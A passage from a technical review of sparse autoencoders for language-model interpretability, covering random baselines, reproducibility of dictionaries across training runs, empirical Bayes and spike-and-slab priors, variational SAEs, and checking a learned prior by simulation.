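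The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. For the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, the variance explained fell from 57 to 43 per cent.

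The frozen encoder is the hardest test of readability, because a latent's label describes what makes it fire, and here that depends largely on random weights. About 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7. With tens of thousands of random projections, some will match recognisable patterns in text by chance. Chance matches are also likely in probing, because the best of 73,728 latents is chosen for each label.

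An even more basic control is to train SAEs on the activations of a transformer with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs still yield features in this case. A random transformer turns different words into different vectors, so a latent can detect a word even though the model has learned nothing. Readable labels for such latents therefore reflect the text as much as the model.

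Comparisons with partly random SAEs gave broadly similar results for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and TopK. Good scores therefore fail to show that an SAE has found true features mainly because the evaluations are weak, whichever of these penalties a researcher uses. An SAE can score well with the wrong directions, as with the misleading plots of sparsity against reconstruction. A new SAE that clearly outperformed all three partly random baselines would provide better evidence, and most of the trained SAEs here did show some advantage.

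### A dictionary as the model's inventory

Paulo and Belrose reported that when a standard SAE was trained twice from different random starting points, the overlap between the two dictionaries could be as low as 30 per cent. If an SAE's dictionary were a complete list of the model's features, both runs should produce the same list.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the right design can make the overlap much larger. They pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximise total similarity, then average the absolute cosines. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from order, sign and scale.

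The penalty matters in their simplest test, which uses 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. By the same score, TopK dictionaries matched the true features at 0.97 and standard L1 dictionaries at 0.63. Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be equivalent if both reconstruct certain data perfectly with at most k active latents and never give two such codes the same activation. The theorem guarantees this for a special set of

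k × C(n, k)²

examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is already 940,800 for the toy problem, which used 50,000 examples. For 50 active latents out of 16,384 it is about 10²⁹⁴. Dictionaries can agree with far less data, as the toy result shows, but the theorem gives no assurance for a language model.

Dictionary size can cause disagreement between runs even when the penalty suits the data. With 160 latents for 80 artificial features, TopK dictionaries matched the true features at 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents can represent the same feature well, and each run may select different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because each dictionary had too few latents to represent every feature and different runs left out different features.

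On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an average agreement of about 0.80. This is close to a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement was also strongly related to firing frequency, which the average doesn't show.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
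| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This relation appeared broadly across SAE types. It reflects the data as well as the design, because a latent in the rarest group fired at most about 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens. Paired latents with higher similarity scores also tended to have closer meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their automated explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

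Song and colleagues found better agreement under TopK than under L1, averaged over the whole dictionary. Delisle and Tan found better agreement under L1, but they compared only the 50 most influential latents. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a penalty can make most of a dictionary reproducible and still leave its most influential latents unstable.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by holding the penalty and dictionary size fixed. They compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with SAEs trained on 500 million activations. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same latent in the larger run.

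| Activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even the smallest sample gave reconstructions close to those of the full run, so a dictionary can reconstruct well long before its individual latents stabilize. The higher figures for ReLU do not show that L1 is more stable, because the two types can differ greatly in how many latents are active.

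The figures may also overstate how reproducible the latents are. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs shared a starting point, the latents may match partly because their directions never moved far from it, as Korznikov and colleagues observed early in the training of a JumpReLU SAE.

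More data reduces disagreement about latents only if the loss has one best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove that smaller and larger samples eventually lead to the same latents, assuming that all the best solutions contain the same features and that training finds one of them. In latent decoupling, two different crosscoders have exactly equal losses, which violates the first assumption. The penalty causes the disagreement in that case. Disagreement about latents that have rarely fired is more likely to come from too little data.

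A dictionary whose latents differ between runs may still describe something stable. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that recur from run to run. The model may use such a subspace consistently even though each SAE divides it differently. Retraining the SAE would then undermine a claim that the model has one feature for each latent, but not necessarily a claim about the subspace.

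### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

A defender of SAEs can accept all four corrections and still use them for discovery, treating each latent as a hypothesis and relying on tests of it for evidence. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that SAEs are better suited to concepts nobody had specified. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, though not necessarily the only one.

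In the crosscoder study, for example, the latent for harmful requests suggested that Gemma represents them in a particular way. Minder and colleagues then wrote new prompts to check when the latent fired and steered the model with it. The results of those tests would hold even if the rest of the dictionary were wrong. Ma and colleagues also recommend treating differences in activation as hypotheses, and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations rather than SAEs as a method.

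Song and colleagues accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but they want evidence that a latent is stable before anyone relies on it for a causal or safety claim. Their requirement is reasonable for claims about a particular latent. It matters less when a researcher has already confirmed the hypothesis by other means, since a rare latent from one run can still reflect something real.

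Testing an SAE's latents can rule out false hypotheses, but it cannot reveal features that the SAE missed. An L1 crosscoder produces too many candidates for the features that chat training added, and the ratio test can screen them with little compute. But when an SAE misses a rare feature, or loses a general one through absorption, there is no candidate to test. These omissions are systematic, so a researcher who tests every latent carefully may still get a biased picture of the model.

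Comparing SAEs with different penalties can expose some of these omissions and show which findings are robust. Crosscoders trained with L1 and with BatchTopK captured the same share of the difference between Gemma's base and chat models, and the L1 latents that passed the ratio tests were about as readable as BatchTopK's. But comparing SAEs won't reveal a feature that is too rare for any of them to learn.

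## Can the prior be learned from the activations?

A researcher can use empirical Bayes to estimate the prior from the activations instead of tuning an SAE's penalty by hand. For a spike-and-slab prior, this means choosing the values of the inclusion probability w, the slab width ψ and the noise variance σ² that make the observed activations most probable.

### Averaging over the codes

That probability is called the marginal likelihood. For one activation it is

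p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

and for a data set it is the product over activations. The integral averages over all possible codes, so a prior scores well only if the codes it considers likely tend to produce activations like the real ones.

The prior can't be learned by minimising the SAE loss over λ, because for any code, ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z) is lowest when λ = 0. The loss omits the constant that makes the prior integrate to one. Under a Laplace prior with scale b, −log p(z) is |z|/b + log 2b for each latent, and the log 2b term, which comes from that constant, stops b from growing without limit.

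Restoring that term creates the opposite problem if training still uses one best code per activation. If every code is zero, the prior density grows without limit as b shrinks towards zero, while the squared error stays finite, so the best penalty is infinitely strong. Averaging over the possible codes for each activation avoids both problems. Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics*, show that the estimated penalty weight then settles at the value where codes inferred from the data have the same average penalty as codes drawn from the prior.

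In the simple problem y = θ + noise, with noise variance 1, the spike-and-slab prior gives each observation the density

m(y) = (1 − w) N(y; 0, 1) + w N(y; 0, 1 + ψ²)

where N(y; 0, v) is a Gaussian density with variance v. Take the priors from the earlier table, a Laplace with b = 0.5 and a spike-and-slab with w = 0.01 and ψ = 5. At y = 1 their densities are almost equal, 0.23 and 0.24. At y = 20 the spike-and-slab density is about ten billion times higher. A larger b would narrow that gap, but it would fit the many small observations worse.

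An expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm can estimate w. It starts with a guess, computes each observation's posterior inclusion probability, uses the average as the next guess, and repeats. If the probabilities for 1,000 observations add up to 12, the new w is 1.2 per cent.

The prior's shape can also be estimated from the data. In *A Flexible Empirical Bayes Approach to Multiple Linear Regression*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a mixture of Gaussians as the prior. They fix the Gaussians' widths, one of which is zero, and estimate only their weights. Such mixtures can approximate the Laplace, spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors. The method took about as long as an L1 regression tuned by cross-validation. It assumes a known matrix of predictors, which could be a trained SAE's dictionary. But every Gaussian is centred on zero, so the learned prior cannot represent a feature whose active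 values cluster around a nonzero value.

When dictionary directions overlap, the marginal likelihood becomes a sum over all 2ⁿ on-off patterns s of the n latents:

p(x) = Σₛ w^m (1 − w)^(n−m) N(x; 0, σ²I + ψ²DₛDₛᵀ)

Here m is the number of latents that are on in the pattern, Dₛ contains only the directions of those latents, and I is the identity matrix. In *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012) keep only the patterns with high posterior probability for each data point. Their model gives each latent its own inclusion probability, so it could learn the very unequal firing rates found in language models.

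A more common approximation, which takes less computation, treats the latents as independent once the data point is known. This is wrong when two similar directions can each explain the same activation, because turning one on makes the other less necessary. Sheikh and colleagues warn that the approximation can bias the dictionary towards perpendicular directions. Their truncated method did better at separating mixed signals. In image denoising, the independence approximation stopped improving as the number of latents grew.

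### Tests outside language models

Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2012), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, compared three versions of a model that explains data as sums of a few factors. One used an L1 penalty, and the other two sampled from the posterior, one under a Laplace prior and the other under a spike-and-slab prior. They hid a random 10 per cent of the entries in each data set, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the hidden entries. They repeated this with 20 random choices of hidden entries and tuned the L1 model on a separate 5 per cent.

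| Data | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial block images | 36 binary pixels | All did well; spike-and-slab did best |
| Natural scenes | 10,000 patches of 144 pixels | Similar with few factors; spike-and-slab much better with 192 |
| Animal attributes | 33 animals, 102 yes-or-no properties | Spike-and-slab better than L1 |
| Newsgroup posts | 100 documents, counts of 200 words | Spike-and-slab better; L1 reconstructions had too few non-zero counts |
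| Human genetic variation | 100 × 200 binary entries | Error similar to L1 with few factors, much lower with many |

The sampled Laplace model helps explain the gap because it has the same prior as L1 but averages over codes, as the spike-and-slab model does. On natural scenes with many factors, both sampled models outperformed L1, and the spike-and-slab model outperformed the Laplace model, so averaging and the spike-and-slab prior each seem to have helped. Sampling is usually slower, but the spike-and-slab model still predicted better than L1 on the data sets where Mohamed and colleagues gave it only as much time as L1 needed, including the time to tune L1.

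These data sets are far smaller than the billions of activations used to train SAEs, but the same test could work on activations. A researcher could infer each code from 90 per cent of an activation's coordinates and predict the rest. Setting λ to zero would no longer automatically give the best score, because a code that fits noise in the visible coordinates would predict the hidden ones badly. An ordinary SAE encoder needs the complete activation, so the researcher would have to find each code by optimisation or sampling.

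In *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, Berkes, Turner and Sahani used the marginal likelihood to assess how sparse a prior for natural images should be. They fitted Student-t priors with different degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean heavier tails and sparser codes. The marginal likelihood rose as the prior became sparser, and the best model had 2.09 degrees of freedom, barely enough for a finite variance. This result supports very sparse priors, but they did not compare the Student-t with a Laplace or spike-and-slab prior. They also doubted that the Student-t was the best choice, because it predicts extremely large values.

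The image-patch dictionaries with the highest marginal likelihood had only 1 to 1.3 directions per dimension, while the GPT-2 dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues had 22. Activations may need more directions than image patches do, but O'Neill and colleagues did not use marginal likelihood to choose that number.

Spike-and-slab priors have also produced useful features. Bengio and colleagues report that a sparse coding model with this prior won a 2011 transfer-learning competition, which tested whether features learned on some data helped with tasks on other data.

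### Variational SAEs

A variational SAE replaces the exact marginal likelihood with a lower bound that is practical to train on. Its encoder outputs a distribution over codes, q(z | x), instead of one code. The bound is

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over codes drawn from q. The first term rewards good reconstruction, and the second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior.

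Choosing a prior by this bound can give the wrong answer. The bound is tight only when q resembles the true posterior, and a sparse prior gives a posterior with many separate peaks, which a single Gaussian fits badly. Berkes and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with 2.5 degrees of freedom. An accurate estimate of the marginal likelihood peaked close to 2.5, while the bound peaked at less sparse priors. On natural images the bound peaked at about 5 degrees of freedom, instead of 2.09.

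Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested variational SAEs on a one-layer language model, with 256 of 2,048 latents active. They used a standard Gaussian prior, which is not sparse, so TopK produced the zeros. The public code they examined fixes the encoder's variance at 1 and never samples. The KL term is then half the squared length of the pre-activations, so the supposedly Bayesian model is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. That penalty can encourage duplicate latents, because a value of 2 adds 4 to the squared length if one latent carries it, but only 2 if two identical latents split it equally.

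Reconstruction became much worse when sampling was turned on and the encoder could learn its variance. The table shows the variance explained without sampling and with the least noise the design allowed.

| Type | No sampling | Least noise |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 75% |
| BatchTopK | 95% | 77% |
| JumpReLU | 92% | 78% |

The noise is added before TopK chooses the active latents, so it can change which ones are chosen. In a trained TopK SAE without sampling, the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations typically differed by 0.0001, while the smallest permitted noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. In one noisier model, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of 256 active latents, compared with 32 expected by chance. With JumpReLU, the set of active latents was more stable, but the model missed its target L0 at high noise levels. Removing the KL term recovered only 4 per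 cent of the lost reconstruction, so the failure came from where the noise was added and is little evidence about Bayesian priors.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, avoid that problem with a design called VAEase, which has no TopK step. The encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the decoder receives the sampled value multiplied by 1 − s. A latent therefore contributes almost nothing when s is near 1 and nearly its full sampled value when s is near 0.

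The prior is again a standard Gaussian, but now the KL term produces sparsity. For each latent it equals

½(s² + μ² − 1 − log s²)

An unused latent has μ = 0 and s = 1, so its penalty is zero. A latent with μ = 1 has a penalty of 2.3 if s is 0.1 and 4.6 if s is 0.01. As s shrinks, the penalty depends mostly on the value's precision rather than its size, so it works much like an L0 penalty. The noise variance is also learned during training, and it determines how much precision is worth the added penalty. The data therefore determine the penalty on an active latent, and there is no λ to tune.

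Lu and colleagues tested VAEase on about two million activations from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Log penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error with the fewest active latents, the best result so far for a variational SAE on a language model. However, Lu and colleagues did not compare it with BatchTopK or JumpReLU, and they did not examine what its latents meant. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that mixing correlated features can also lower error at a low L0.

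### Has anyone trained a spike-and-slab or horseshoe SAE?

Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior as a next step. A version exists for other kinds of data. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use an encoder that gives each latent a probability ω of being on, as well as a mean and standard deviation for its value when it is. The KL term for each latent is

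(ω/2)(s² + μ² − 1 − log s²) + ω log(ω/w) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − w))

The first part is the VAEase cost multiplied by the probability that the latent is on. The rest penalises the encoder for departing from the inclusion probability w. With the encoder held fixed, the best w is the average of ω over the data, which is the same update as in EM. Solomon and colleagues also learn w during training, but the random on-off switches make gradients hard to compute. They tested the method on CT scans, a heat equation and filling in missing parts of images.

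*Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) departs less from a fixed prior. It keeps the Laplace distribution but learns a separate scale for each latent, with all dictionary directions fixed at length one. Common and rare latents can then have different priors, but the rare ones still have to be weak.

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) starts from the likelihood of a mixture model, in which latents compete to explain each input. The resulting SAE has no decoder and no sparsity penalty. On images of handwritten digits, a probe on its latents reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.3 per cent for a standard SAE. The latents resembled whole digits more than parts that add together. Such latents suit data where each input belongs to one class, but a token can have many features at once.

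No published language-model SAE seems to put a horseshoe prior or a full spike-and-slab prior on its latents. Researchers have put horseshoe priors on network weights instead. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta, 2026) puts one on all the weights and biases of a generative network, and *Unsupervised learning with contrastive latent variable models* (2018) puts one on the weights that connect latents to data. With sparse weights, each latent affects few outputs, but any number of latents can still be active on one input.

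No explicitly Bayesian SAE appears to have beaten BatchTopK or JumpReLU on a language model. Baker and Li's sampled models did worse than both, and VAEase has not yet been compared with them in that setting.

### Checking a prior by simulation

A researcher can test a prior without building a new SAE. If the prior is right, activations simulated from it should look like real ones when they pass through the same encoder. The check has four steps:

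1. Freeze a trained dictionary and fit the prior and noise variance on some of the texts.
2. Draw codes from the fitted prior, multiply them by the dictionary, and add noise.
3. Run the SAE's encoder on these simulated activations and on real activations from other texts.
4. Compare the two sets of codes, and repeat the simulation to see how much each statistic varies by chance.

An improper prior, such as the one behind L0, needs a finite slab before this is possible.

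Step 3 matters because an encoder's codes can differ from the prior even when the prior is correct. Fang and colleagues generated images of bars from a known spike-and-slab prior and gave several methods the correct dictionary. Codes from the two MAP methods were more concentrated at zero than the prior, while samples from the posterior matched it. Someone who compared the MAP codes directly with the prior would therefore have rejected a correct model.

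The most informative statistics are those the researcher did not use to fit the prior. If every latent has its own fitted inclusion probability, simulated firing rates will almost automatically be close to the real ones, but simulated co-occurrence rates can still be wrong. For the earlier France and Paris latents, which each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, independent switches predict about 100 joint firings in a million tokens, give or take 10. If Paris fires on half of the France tokens, the real count is 5,000.

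The number of active latents is another good test. If latents switch on independently and an average of 50 are active, the standard deviation of that number cannot exceed about 7, even if the latents have different firing rates. For magnitudes, the researcher could compare histograms for individual latents and the strongest latent's share of the total on each token. Simulating whole passages would also test the temporal and spatial priors from the earlier section.

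### Why the likelihood may not find the right dictionary

Passing such a check doesn't prove that the dictionary is right, because a different dictionary with a different prior may fit equally well. In another experiment with the bars, Fang and colleagues gave their method twice as many latents as bars and let it learn both the inclusion probability and the lengths of the directions. It learned two copies of each bar, each with half the true inclusion probability. On natural images, the learned inclusion probability fell proportionally as the dictionary grew, so the expected number of active latents stayed nearly constant. That number is therefore easier to interpret than the inclusion probability.

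Learning the prior doesn't prevent absorption either. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, a parent feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs. Its child is present on 5 per cent, always with the parent. The table gives the average negative log probability of an input, in nats, after fitting each prior as well as possible, if every active feature has strength 1 and noise is negligible. Lower is better.

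| Dictionary | Independent latents | Prior that learns co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Parent, parent + child | 0.70 | 0.69 |

If the prior treats latents as independent, the absorbed dictionary has a higher likelihood than the true one, because its latents are closer to independent than the true features are. A prior that learns which latents co-occur gives both dictionaries the same likelihood. Choosing the true one would then require another assumption, such as the preference for general features in Matryoshka SAEs, or evidence about how the model uses the directions.

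Inference also takes a lot of compute. Fang and colleagues' first dictionary for natural images had 256 directions and Mohamed and colleagues used up to 192 factors, while language-model dictionaries often have tens of thousands of latents. Fitting a prior to a frozen dictionary on a sample of tokens would take much less compute than learning both together, but it would keep any errors already in the dictionary.

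A higher likelihood may not make latents easier to interpret. In Oursland's digit experiments, a lower loss did not correspond to better features. Among Baker and Li's models without sampling, those that reconstructed activations better tended to have more latents that rarely fired. The likelihood measures how well a model predicts activations, and a latent that mixes two features can improve those predictions as much as one with a clear meaning.
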